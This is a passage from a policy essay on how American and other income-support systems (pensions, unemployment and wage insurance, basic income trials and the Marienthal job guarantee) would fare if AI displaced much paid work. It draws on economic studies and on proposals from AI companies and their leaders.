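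The estimate depends heavily on how much AI can do. The group's forecast comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025). Arnon calculates that AI could affect work worth 40 percent of GDP, but that firms will eventually find it worthwhile to automate only 23 percent of that work. On the work they automate, they save 25 percent of labor costs at first and 40 percent later. In this forecast, AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and the economy is 3.7 percent larger by 2075 than it would be without AI.

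These assumptions look dated. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, and most of the savings estimates come from studies of early tools such as the first version of ChatGPT. Arnon also leaves out new products and any effect AI has on the pace of invention, and warns that better data could change the results a great deal. But a larger productivity gain would not rescue the program either. If the gain raised wages, new pensions would rise too, and if it went to the owners of machines, the payroll tax would not apply to it.

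The gap has since grown. *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (Shin, 2026) puts it at 4.65 percent of taxable pay, up mainly because the group now expects Americans to keep having about 1.6 children each. Congress could close the gap by raising the payroll tax from 12.4 to 17.1 percent. If Congress does nothing, Social Security will be able to pay only 60 percent of promised benefits by 2100.

### Pensions that follow wages

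Whether pensions follow wages or output makes little difference when the two grow at similar rates, but it would matter a great deal if their growth rates diverged. The table shows how a pension that starts at $25,000 would change over 20 years, in today's prices.

| The pension follows | Wages and output per person both grow 1.5% a year | Output per person grows 5%, wages stand still | Output per person grows 5%, wages fall 2% |
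|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Wages | $33,700 | $25,000 | $16,700 |
| Output per person | $33,700 | $66,300 | $66,300 |

A pension that follows wages normally lets retired people share in economic growth. If wages stagnate while machines make the country richer, the pension stagnates too. If wages fall, retired people would be better off with a pension that follows prices.

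Germany's system relies on wages even more than the American one. Workers and employers together contribute 18.6 percent of wages up to a cap. Each year at the average wage earns a worker one pension point, and from July 2025 a point was worth €40.79 a month, so 45 years at average pay earned about €1,836 a month. The value of a point generally rises with wages, for existing pensioners as well as new ones. An 85-year-old German's pension therefore keeps up with current wages, while an 85-year-old American's is roughly what it was at the start, adjusted for prices. Until 2031 German law also guarantees that a standard pension will be at least 48 percent of average pay, but this would not make pensions grow if wages stagnated.

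Germany is better prepared in another respect. Its federal government already covers more than a fifth of pension costs from general taxes, and the law doesn't allow pensions to fall when wages do. If wages collapsed, German taxpayers would have to make up the difference, while American retirees would face an automatic cut.

Letting pensions lag behind the economy also makes public finances look healthier than they are. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point for 30 years, federal debt would be lower by 39 percent of GDP. Most of the reduction would come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, including spending on the pensions of people who had already retired. They doubt that voters would accept retirees falling so far behind everyone else, and think politicians might give back much of the money.

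### People who never earn a pension

Americans generally need ten years of work to qualify for a retirement pension of their own. Social Security averages their 35 best years of earnings and counts missing years as zero. Under the 2026 formula, someone who earns $60,000 a year for 35 years, adjusted for wage growth, gets about $28,200 a year at the full pension age. Someone who loses their job to a machine after 15 years at the same pay and never works again gets about $17,200. The formula replaces a larger share of low average earnings, so this person gets 61 percent of the 35-year pension for 43 percent of the work.

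A person without a work record may be able to claim on a husband's or wife's. Otherwise they can apply for Supplemental Security Income, which paid an individual up to $994 a month in 2026. To qualify, they would need to have very little other income and no more than $2,000 in savings, not counting a home and a car. Anyone with more than that would have to spend the excess first.

This fault would take decades to appear. A 22-year-old who finds no work in 2026 reaches the full pension age of 67 in 2071. So far, young people who are no longer being hired in occupations exposed to AI seem mostly to find other jobs, which still count toward a pension. Under full automation, a whole generation could reach old age with no record of work.

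### Repairs

The simplest fix is to pay for pensions partly out of general revenue, raised from the consumption or capital taxes that would replace taxes on wages. Replacing half of payroll tax revenue in 2025 would have cost about $660 billion, or roughly 2 percent of GDP.

The United States already does this for doctors' bills and prescription drugs under Medicare, its health program for the elderly. The federal government pays 75 percent of the cost of these benefits, patients' premiums cover most of the rest, and the government adjusts both every year to match expected spending. Medicare's Trustees therefore expect this part of the program to be able to pay its bills indefinitely, although it takes a growing amount from taxpayers.

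President Franklin Roosevelt had a political reason for not financing Social Security from general taxes. He said in 1941 that because workers had contributed, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program", as the Institute for New Economic Thinking recounts. People whose pensions came from general taxes would have a weaker claim to have paid for them. How much that matters once few people work depends on what keeps any support in place.

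A pension based on residence would cover people who never qualify for an earned one, which paying for existing pensions out of general revenue would not. New Zealand uses general taxes to pay a pension to nearly everyone aged 65 and over who has lived there long enough, whether or not they ever had a job. The retirement and survivors' part of Social Security cost $1.45 trillion in 2025. Split equally, that would have given every American aged 65 and over about $23,000. But a flat payment would cut the larger pensions of people who paid more for them, so a government would probably have to introduce it gradually or add an earned pension on top.

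A pension based on residence can still fall behind an automated economy if it is tied to wages. New Zealand sets the pension for a couple at about two thirds of the average wage after tax. To prevent this, it would have to tie the payment to output or consumption per person instead.

Governments could also lower the pension age for older workers who lose their jobs. Many Americans already turn to Social Security when they lose work. After the recession of 2007–09, which eliminated 8.8 million jobs, many older workers claimed their pensions early or applied for disability insurance, as Edwards describes. Claiming at 62 rather than 67 now cuts the monthly payment by 30 percent for life. The government could waive that reduction for displaced workers. At the average benefit, this would cost roughly $7 billion a year for every million people who claimed at 62.

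Early retirement helps only people near the end of their careers. An accountant who lost their job at 52 would wait eight years for a pension even if the pension age fell to 60. Early retirement can also encourage layoffs. Finland used to let older unemployed people draw benefits until their pension began, which made it easier for employers to dismiss workers old enough to qualify. When Finland raised the qualifying age from 53 to 55 in 1997, fewer people aged 53 and 54 became unemployed.

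Edwards suggests a partial benefit that would let workers below the pension age draw some of their pension while working fewer hours. Social Security would later adjust their full pension for what they had already received and the taxes they had continued to pay. This would suit people whose jobs shrink gradually but do little for those who lose their jobs.

### Pensioners as a precedent

Retired people show that a country can support millions who do no paid work. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that governments need no new ideas to deal with unemployment caused by AI. They can tax income from work and capital, pay generous unemployment benefits, and provide child allowances, education and health care to everyone. Bruenig points out that Americans already go from employed to not employed more than 60 million times a year.

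As the editor notes in the introduction to the essay, most Americans have no job at any given time. Counting children, a little under half the population had a job in November 2026. Of the roughly 180 million people who didn't, about 65 million were under 16 and about 50 million were 65 or older. The rest were mostly students, people caring for relatives, people with disabilities and the unemployed.

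Public support has worked well for old people. The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites estimates that, without Social Security, more than 40 percent of people aged 65 and over would be poor in nearly a third of American states. With it, their poverty rate is below 10 percent in nearly two thirds of states.

Automation would also weaken the common objection that generous benefits discourage people from working. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* makes the case that the disincentive matters less as human labor becomes less valuable. That is right for full automation, but during a long transition employers would still need many people to work, and governments would still need the taxes on their wages.

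The comparison has limits, because many of the people in these figures, including most children and many caregivers, live on the wages of a parent or partner. If those wages stopped, the state would have to support the worker as well as the family. Paying the average Social Security benefit to each of the roughly 160 million people who now have jobs would cost more than $3.6 trillion a year, over a tenth of American output, on top of existing government spending. An economy twice the size could afford that far more easily, provided the state could tax it.

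Voters may also see displaced workers differently from pensioners, who have usually worked for decades and whose situation nearly everyone expects to share. Bruenig cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI-caused unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 percent preferred direct income support.

The same payment would also cover less of a younger person's expenses. About four in five older American households own their home, and most of them have paid off the mortgage. A 35-year-old who lost their job to a machine would be more likely to have rent to pay and children to raise, and might need support for another 50 years.

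## Cash support, from unemployment insurance to a basic income

A 35-year-old who loses a job to a machine might need support for a few months or for the rest of their life, and nobody can tell which at the time of the layoff. Most existing programs for people of working age are designed to last a few months. They replace part of the lost wage until the worker finds another job, so they work only if another job is available.

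### Between one job and the next

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own. In the United States it typically replaces about half of the previous wage, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks. Someone who earned $1,000 a week can collect about $13,000 in total. A graduate who has never found a job gets nothing, because eligibility depends on past earnings.

A federal program from 1970 extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) criticizes the program for starting late and unevenly, which has repeatedly forced Congress to pass emergency extensions. Studies cited there found that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. Families cut their spending sharply once the benefits ran out. The worst failures were administrative.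 During the pandemic, states with old computer systems took months to start emergency payments and paid billions of dollars improperly.

Wage insurance helps people who take a lower-paid job after losing their old one. An American program for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to imports paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $38,000 would have received $5,000 a year. If the offer got that person back to work ten weeks sooner, the government would have saved about $4,600 in unemployment benefits and collected tax on ten more weeks of pay. Anthropic cites American evidence that such savings cover the whole cost, but evaluations in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

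The American wage insurance program was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which lapsed in 2022. 凤凰网's *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), a Chinese overview of proposals for sharing the gains from AI, points out that advocates of wage insurance rarely explain how an official would establish that AI caused a pay cut. Covering everyone who is laid off would avoid the question but cost more.

Large government retraining programs have mostly had disappointing results, and the Chinese news site ifeng.com reports that an Anthropic paper from August found no lasting improvement in employment or income from them. Career counseling and help with job searches raise earnings modestly. The best results come from short courses that train people for specific jobs at specific employers, but applicants to these courses are usually screened, so the courses may not work as well for everyone. AI adds the risk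 that a machine may be able to do the new job before the trainee has learned it.

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor, started in June with more than $500 million for education and training. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Goldman forecasts that 15 million Americans could lose their jobs, and the money would come to about $33 for each of them. It can pay for research into which courses work, but a government would have to pay for the courses themselves.

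### Slowing adoption down

Suppose a region can retrain 100 people a year. If employers lay off 100 people a year for three years, everyone can start retraining right away. If they lay off all 300 in the first year, the last 100 wait two years, and some give up.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) estimates how many displaced workers would leave the labor force for good. In the model, AI eventually replaces the same amount of work in every case, and only the speed differs. When adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, 8 percent of displaced workers leave, a figure chosen to match past experience. When it takes 4.4 years, 26 percent leave. With faster adoption, workers wait longer for training, and those who finish it enter their new occupations all at once, which lowers pay there. More of them therefore choose retirement or a disability benefit over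 waiting.

At the peak of the slower transition, one more layoff costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, because it lengthens their wait. Employers have no reason to take this cost into account. Even so, Levy Yeyati finds that the faster transition is better overall if the remaining gain in productivity exceeds 7.2 percent, counting the value of free time to those who leave work. Estimates of what AI will add range from below that threshold to above it. The people who dropped out of work benefit from the gain only if somebody shares it with them.

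In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) calculate how much a government should have slowed an earlier wave of automation. American workers who held routine jobs in 1985 earned 16 percent less by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations. Lehr and Restrepo estimate from the data that only 2.7 percent of these workers moved to unaffected jobs each year, so it would take 26 years for half to leave. They conclude that taxing the automating machines at 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, then phasing out the tax, would have eliminated the losses of the group as a whole.

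Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slowing the invention of machines that replace workers. A small tax on these machines stops firms only from buying those that are barely cheaper than a worker, so the economy loses little, and the government can give the revenue to households. Slower invention, by contrast, makes every machine worse than it would otherwise be. They would prefer to help workers displaced by machines directly, but a government can't easily tell them apart from people who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons.

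Beraja and Zorzi (2023) reach a similar conclusion without appealing to fairness. Displaced workers need money most at the start, when they can't borrow against later earnings, and firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms also ignore the sales other firms lose when they lay off workers. Suppose ten firms share a market, and each layoff saves the employer $10,000 but cuts the worker's spending by $30,000. The employer loses only $3,000 of those sales, so it goes ahead. If all ten do the same, each saves $10,000 but loses $30,000 in sales. The loss shrinks if the owners spend their higher profits or if the workers receive other income, so the argument supports cash payments as much as it supports slowing automation.

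All of these models assume that displaced workers have other jobs to move into, and slower adoption gives them time to make the move. Under full automation, slower adoption would only delay the loss of their wages, although the delay could still help people close to retirement and give governments time to prepare.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, when American unemployment was 4.3 percent. It proposes measures for three levels of disruption.

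| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance; training grants; easier entry to licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy workers; investment accounts for everyone |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and to new graduates who can't find work; rules and incentives to slow displacement |
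| Above historical peaks | Open-ended support that converges on the same amount for everyone; new taxes; possibly a basic income or public funds that own shares in AI companies |

Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the case in the last row, and it warns that some of its early measures could do harm there. Wage insurance, for example, pays only people who have a job, so it would not reach most people if jobs disappeared.

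The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for these measures because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. If 10 out of 100 workers lose their jobs and 26 percent of those 10 stop looking, as in Levy Yeyati's fast transition, the rate is only 7.6 percent. Anthropic also recommends watching labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income. But in the most extreme scenario of its economics team's model, introduced in *What will our economic future look like?*, growth reaches 15.4 percent a year by 2030 while unemployment rises to 11.9 percent. That is lower than the American rate in April 2020 (14.8 percent) or in 1933 (about 25 percent). The economy could therefore change drastically without unemployment reaching the level at which the framework considers permanent support.

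Anthropic also has a financial interest in these proposals. It sells a product that may displace workers, and when it published the framework it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). The proposed tax credits would go to firms that adopt AI, which include its customers, and it wants the investment accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies. But it also lists taxes on AI use among the possible sources of money, and its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) said that such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce the company's revenue and profit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds a commitment of $350 million for research and fellowships, which is 0.4 percent of what the company raised from investors in November. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and most of them come from independent economists, but it is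 a reason to look closely at who would pay.

### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Support that has no end date and pays the same amount to everyone without work would become a UBI if it also went to people who have work or wealth. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes the best-known American proposal, the "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult, from Andrew Yang's campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination.

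The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, or a tenth of the country's roughly $32 trillion economy. A tax of about 12 percent on all personal income would raise that much. But most people would pay the tax as well as receive the money. The table shows five adults whose average income is $100,000, close to the American average.

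| Income | Payment | 12% tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $25,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | +$9,000 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $325,000 | $12,000 | $39,000 | −$27,000 |

The government pays out $60,000, but only $27,000 moves from one person to another, so supporters of UBI regard the gross cost as misleading. The gross cost still matters because the government has to collect the tax on top of existing taxes. Some of what counts as personal income, such as medical care under public programs, is also hard to tax, so the true rate would be higher.

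A government could also reduce the cost by replacing existing benefits. Subtracting $12,000 a year from the pensions of about 65 million adults on Social Security would save almost $800 billion, and ending unemployment insurance, food stamps and the main cash benefits for the poor would save roughly $300 billion more. That would leave a cost of about $2.1 trillion. But the savings would come largely from people who need the money. Pensioners would gain nothing, and a disabled person who receives the maximum of $994 a month in Supplemental Security Income would gain $72 a year in cash but lose food stamps worth far more.

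Growth would make a fixed payment much cheaper. The table uses today's prices and population.

| Size of the economy | $12,000 per adult, gross | After replacing benefits | Payment if it stayed at a tenth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 trillion (now) | 10% | 7% | $12,000 |
| $64 trillion | 5% | 3% | $24,000 |
| $320 trillion | 1% | 0.7% | $120,000 |

The United States could afford to pay every adult $12,000 a year, about a tenth of its current output, if voters accepted the taxes. That is only about three quarters of the official poverty line for a person living alone. If the economy were ten times as large, the same share of output could replace most people's wages, but the years before it reached that size would be difficult.

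Critics also ask why a government should send money to people who don't need it. It could instead pay $12,000 to people with no income and reduce the payment gradually to zero at an income of $50,000. That would require much less tax. But people would lose 24 cents of the payment for every dollar they earned, which has the same effect as a 24 percent tax on low earners. The UBI in the example takes 12 cents of each dollar earned from everyone. Targeting makes more sense as paid work disappears and the disincentive to work matters less. But by then, nearly everyone except large owners of capital would qualify.

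### What the experiments found

Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* counts more than 250 trials of regular cash payments that American organizations have run in the past decade. The table shows the most informative programs worldwide and one new trial.

| Program | Who receives it | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21–40 with low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 4.1 percentage points fewer in the labor force; 1–2 fewer hours a week |
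| GiveDirectly, Kenya, since 2018 | Adults in 124 villages | About $22.50 a month for two or twelve years | No overall fall; a shift from wage work to small businesses |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Almost every resident | Varies yearly; $1,606 in 2019 | No overall fall in employment; more part-time work |
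| AI Dividend, United States, 2026 | 25–50 workers who lost jobs or pay to AI | $1,000 a month for one year | No results yet |

The OpenResearch trial has the most detailed data. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, compared the recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month. Excluding the payments, the recipients' yearly income was about $1,800 lower than the comparison group's. Other adults in their homes also worked less, so household earnings fell by 29 cents for each dollar paid. A household that received $12,000 was about $8,500 better off. Recipients used most of the time they gained from working less for leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small improvements in the quality of their jobs.

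*With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the think tank CBPP, reads the results more favorably. It notes that the fall in working time was among people in their twenties, who spent more than half of the freed time on education, and that the trial detected no effect on employment at ages 30 to 40. This reading is plausible, but dividing a sample into groups makes chance patterns more likely, and recipients did not earn significantly more degrees.

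Recipients spent most of the money on everyday expenses, with smaller increases in spending on education and durable goods. The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes research which found that recipients' physical health did not improve and their mental health improved only in the first year. Finnish recipients reported less stress and more confidence in their future than the comparison group, but few people in either group answered the survey. In Kenya the payments improved diets. Poor Kenyan villagers lacked food and money to start a business, whereas poor Americans more often lack things that $1,000 a month can't buy, such as affordable housing or a cure for a chronic illness.

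Smaller American trials show better results for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, counts 30 randomized trials with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points. This average gives a trial with a few dozen recipients as much weight as OpenResearch's. In Finland, the government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits during the second year, so the six additional days of work may not be due to the basic income.

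The AI Dividend is the only program in the table for people whom AI has displaced. Its initial $300,000 is enough to pay 25 people for a year. Gizmodo reports that the organizers hope to distribute $3 million by the end of 2026 with help from AI companies. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) points out that the program does not meet the network's definition of a basic income, which has to go to everyone.

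### Why trials cannot settle the matter

Someone who quits a $30,000 job for three years of $12,000 payments will have to find another job when the money stops. Few people would take that risk, so a short trial probably understates how much people would cut back on work if the payments lasted for life. Expected duration also affected behavior in Kenya, where villagers who expected twelve years of payments started more businesses than those who expected two, even while both groups were receiving the same monthly amount.

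A trial with 1,000 recipients is also too small to affect the wider economy. Employers don't have to raise pay to keep their staff, landlords have no reason to raise rents, and donors provide the money, so nobody's taxes go up. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but it replaces only a small part of a wage.

The largest difference is that the people in these trials could still work. In the OpenResearch trial, the payments raised household income by about 40 percent, and most of the other income came from earnings. Researchers mostly wanted to know whether cash would make people work less, which would hardly matter if machines did nearly everything. A government would then need to know whether people could live well on the payment alone for fifty years, and whether they could rely on it. Retired people's lives offer better evidence on that than any cash experiment so far,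 even though most of them had careers first.

### Prices and rents

If the government taxes one person and pays another, the amount of money in the economy stays the same. Prices rise only for things that recipients want more of and producers can't easily supply. The best test comes from another GiveDirectly program in Kenya, which gave one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households. The money amounted to about 15 percent of the local economy, but prices rose by about 0.1 percent. Shops and workshops had spare capacity and could sell more without charging more.

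Housing in a crowded city has no such spare capacity. If eleven families compete for ten apartments and each receives another $1,000 a month, rents could rise until landlords have most of the money. New construction would limit the increase. If builders can profitably add apartments at rents $200 a month above the old level, rents can't stay higher than that for long. A UBI would also let people live where housing is cheap, especially if they no longer needed to be near a job. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial were more likely to move to a different area. The objection is therefore stronger for places that restrict building than for the country as a whole. A tax on land could recover part of what landlords gained.

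### What Amodei, Musk and Altman want

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats a basic income as a last resort. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes an essay in which he writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term support, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains could pay for it. He has also called universal basic income "better than nothing" but would prefer a society in which "everyone can contribute".

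Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" that would let people have whatever goods and services they want. He expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years and says there will be no need to save. According to 凤凰网, he argues that AI will make output grow faster than the money supply, so prices will fall and the government can send out checks.

This argument has some merit, but only if growth is extremely fast. Suppose people hold $20 trillion in money and increase their holdings in proportion to their spending. If output grows by 3 percent a year, the government could create about $600 billion a year without raising prices, less than a fifth of the cost of giving every adult $12,000. At 30 percent growth, it could create $6 trillion. These figures are upper limits, because banks create much of the money supply when they lend. American prices were still rising in late 2026. Anyone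 who stopped saving now because of Musk's forecast would be taking a serious risk.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved away from cash support. In 2016 he offered to fund a basic income experiment, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). He gave $14 million to the OpenResearch trial, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent*. But in May 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that fixed payments alone would not be enough. He now favors public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", under which everyone would get a share of a future AI model's capacity, which they could use, sell or give away.

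Altman argues that a fixed payment would fall behind a growing economy, much as a pension tied to prices would. Tying the payment to output, as in the last column of the cost table, would solve that problem too. A share of compute would also be a risky source of income, because most people would have to sell theirs to pay for food and rent, and its price could fall steeply in a year when chips became plentiful. Companies such as OpenAI would supply the compute, so recipients would depend on them for income as well as software.

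## What work gives besides income

A payment can replace a person's wage without making that person needed. Restrepo describes this loss at the end of the paper on wages after AGI. Work has given people recognition that their efforts made society better off, and the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working today. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" once machines can do everything.

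The economy needs workers as a whole more than it needs any one of them. If a single accountant quit today, the economy would barely change, but the accountant's colleagues, clients and family would notice. Most people probably get their sense of being needed from people they know, and some of those people would still need them if they had no job.

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who felt that "one isn't really alive" when shut in at home alone, and who missed the factory for more than its wages.

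Jahoda later listed what jobs provide besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a recognized place in society, and regular activity. The villagers had lost all of these, but they had also become very poor, so we can't tell how much of their misery payments could have prevented.

### Unemployed, retired and rich

Unemployed people are on average much unhappier than people with jobs. The psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled more than 300 studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34 percent of the unemployed and 16 percent of the employed. Studies that follow the same people over time indicate that unemployment causes distress, though unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs. The gap between the unemployed and the employed was wider in countries with weak unemployment benefits, so lack of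 money probably explains some of it.

Boredom seems to explain less of the unhappiness of unemployed people. In a 2010 German study, Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked people how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people and felt sadder while doing the same things. But their average day was about as pleasant, because they spent the hours when others were working on things most people enjoy more than work.

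Retired people don't have jobs either, yet retirement does most of them no such harm. Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used data from 1984 to 2009 to follow Germans from working age into retirement. People who retired from a job were on average as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before, while people who had been unemployed for a long time became substantially more satisfied when they retired. The long-term unemployed had no job before or after retiring, and their days can't have changed much, but nobody expected them to work any longer.

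A pension is also more secure than unemployment benefits, and a pensioner doesn't have to apply for jobs or answer to an employment office. Hetschko and colleagues allowed for changes in income and other circumstances, but the relief from these pressures is hard to separate from the effect of a change in what others expect. Still, British evidence also suggests that others' expectations matter. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people, especially men, felt better when more people in their region or household were also out of work.

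Most families in Marienthal had nobody in work, but sharing their unemployment did not protect them from apathy. They were much poorer than today's unemployed, and they had all grown up expecting to work, which a few years without jobs would not change. The norm of having a job probably accounts for a large part of the harm of joblessness in rich countries, but it may take a generation to fade after the jobs go. People who lost their jobs early, while most of their neighbors still had theirs, would suffer most from it.

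Lottery winners show what people do when they can afford to stop working. Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize, so someone who won $1 million would earn roughly $10,000 less a year. A later survey found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the gains in day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Money from outside work therefore seems to do people no harm, but because most winners kept working, they provide little evidence about life without a job.

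### Paid work against cash alone

To separate the value of work from the value of its pay, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without work. Hussam and colleagues did this in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. The refugees have no legal right to work there, and many spend hours a day idle. The researchers randomly assigned 745 adults, by neighborhood, to one of three groups for eight weeks.

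People in the work group walked around their block four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what their neighbors were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The other two groups only answered a short weekly survey. One received a small fee for this, and the other received as much as the workers earned.

| | Small fee | Cash | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly payment (taka) | 50 | 450 | about 450 |
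| Wellbeing, compared with the small-fee group | – | +0.06 | +0.21 |
| Where people ranked their own value to their family | – | −0.06 | +0.11 |

The wellbeing index combines standardized measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, control and stability. The gain from cash was too small to distinguish from chance, although 450 taka ($5.30) could at least double what a refugee consumed in a week. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, while a year of weekly counseling in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15.

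At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week. Of these, 97 percent wanted it, and 73 percent of those would do it for no pay. Among people willing to work for nothing, 78 percent still chose the work when the alternative was 200 taka for answering a short survey. About 55 percent of all the workers were therefore willing to give up 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, in order to work unpaid. (The paper's abstract puts the share at 66 percent.)

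Several items on Jahoda's list did little to explain the gain. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to their wellbeing. People who had spent more of each day idle before the trial gained no more than others. Workers talked to slightly more people, but mostly on their days off. The clearest change was in how people ranked their own worth to their families. Men ranked themselves higher when they worked and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

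The men brought home the same money either way, so the difference for them was having earned it. Their community expects men to provide, which looks like the same norm that seems to hurt unemployed Germans. The norm persisted even though few people there had jobs. A universal payment would not give anyone the status of a provider, because everyone in the household would receive it.

The refugees' job was part-time and had an undemanding employer. The refugee trial can't show how people would feel about a full-time job, or about years without a job in a rich country with more to do. In the OpenResearch trial, people who received $1,000 a month worked slightly less and spent most of the freed time on leisure, so they evidently did not value every hour of work for its own sake.

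### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after Jahoda's study, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The job guarantee ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner, who helped design it, report its results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

Anyone who had been out of work for at least nine months could take part. After about eight weeks of training, participants either took a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise, which paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation. They renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and planned a bike trail. The service adapted hours and tasks to people's health and family duties. They could refuse a job without losing their benefits,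 but nobody who was offered one after the training refused.

Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021 they compared the early starters with those still waiting. All scores except income run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large for the early group.

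| | Started early | Still waiting | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | under 1% |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Structure of the day | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | 31% |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61% |

Only about 43 people answered most of these questions, so the trial could easily have missed modest effects. It also can't separate the effect of work from the effect of money, because the early group's income was 44 percent higher. The refugee trial makes it more plausible that the jobs themselves helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in Austria was due to them.

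People still waiting for their jobs already rated their social status at 0.61, compared with 0.50 among similar unemployed people in nearby towns. Knowing that a job was coming may have been enough to change how they saw themselves. Only a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between early and late starters. A year later, participants still scored higher than people in those towns on status and on the benefits that Jahoda listed.

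The guarantee did not seem to take jobs from others. Long-term unemployment fell below 1 percent of the working-age population, while short-term unemployment rose no more than in comparable towns. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Most of the difference came from subsidized jobs, but participants also spent 17 percent more days in unsubsidized ones.

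Spending on benefits and programs was €1,092 a month per person, compared with €850 in the other towns. Until the end of 2022, the additional cost was €388 a month and participants' additional income was €390. The state therefore spent about as much as it would have by giving them the same raise in cash, and whatever else the jobs provided came at no extra cost.

Automation would make guaranteed jobs a worse bargain for the state. Suppose a job pays $2,000 a month, supervision and materials cost $500, and the product sells for $1,000. The job costs the state $1,500, less than a cash payment of $2,000. If machines bring the price of the product down to $100, the job costs $2,400. The state would be paying $400 a month more than the cash payment to provide structure, company and recognition. That might still be worth it, but participants would know that a machine could have built the bike trail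 overnight. Helping elderly neighbors would remain more useful, because some of them want a person's company.

### Whether support should depend on working

A job guarantee offers people work, whereas a work requirement takes away their income if they refuse to work. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask when a government should do more than let people choose whether to work.

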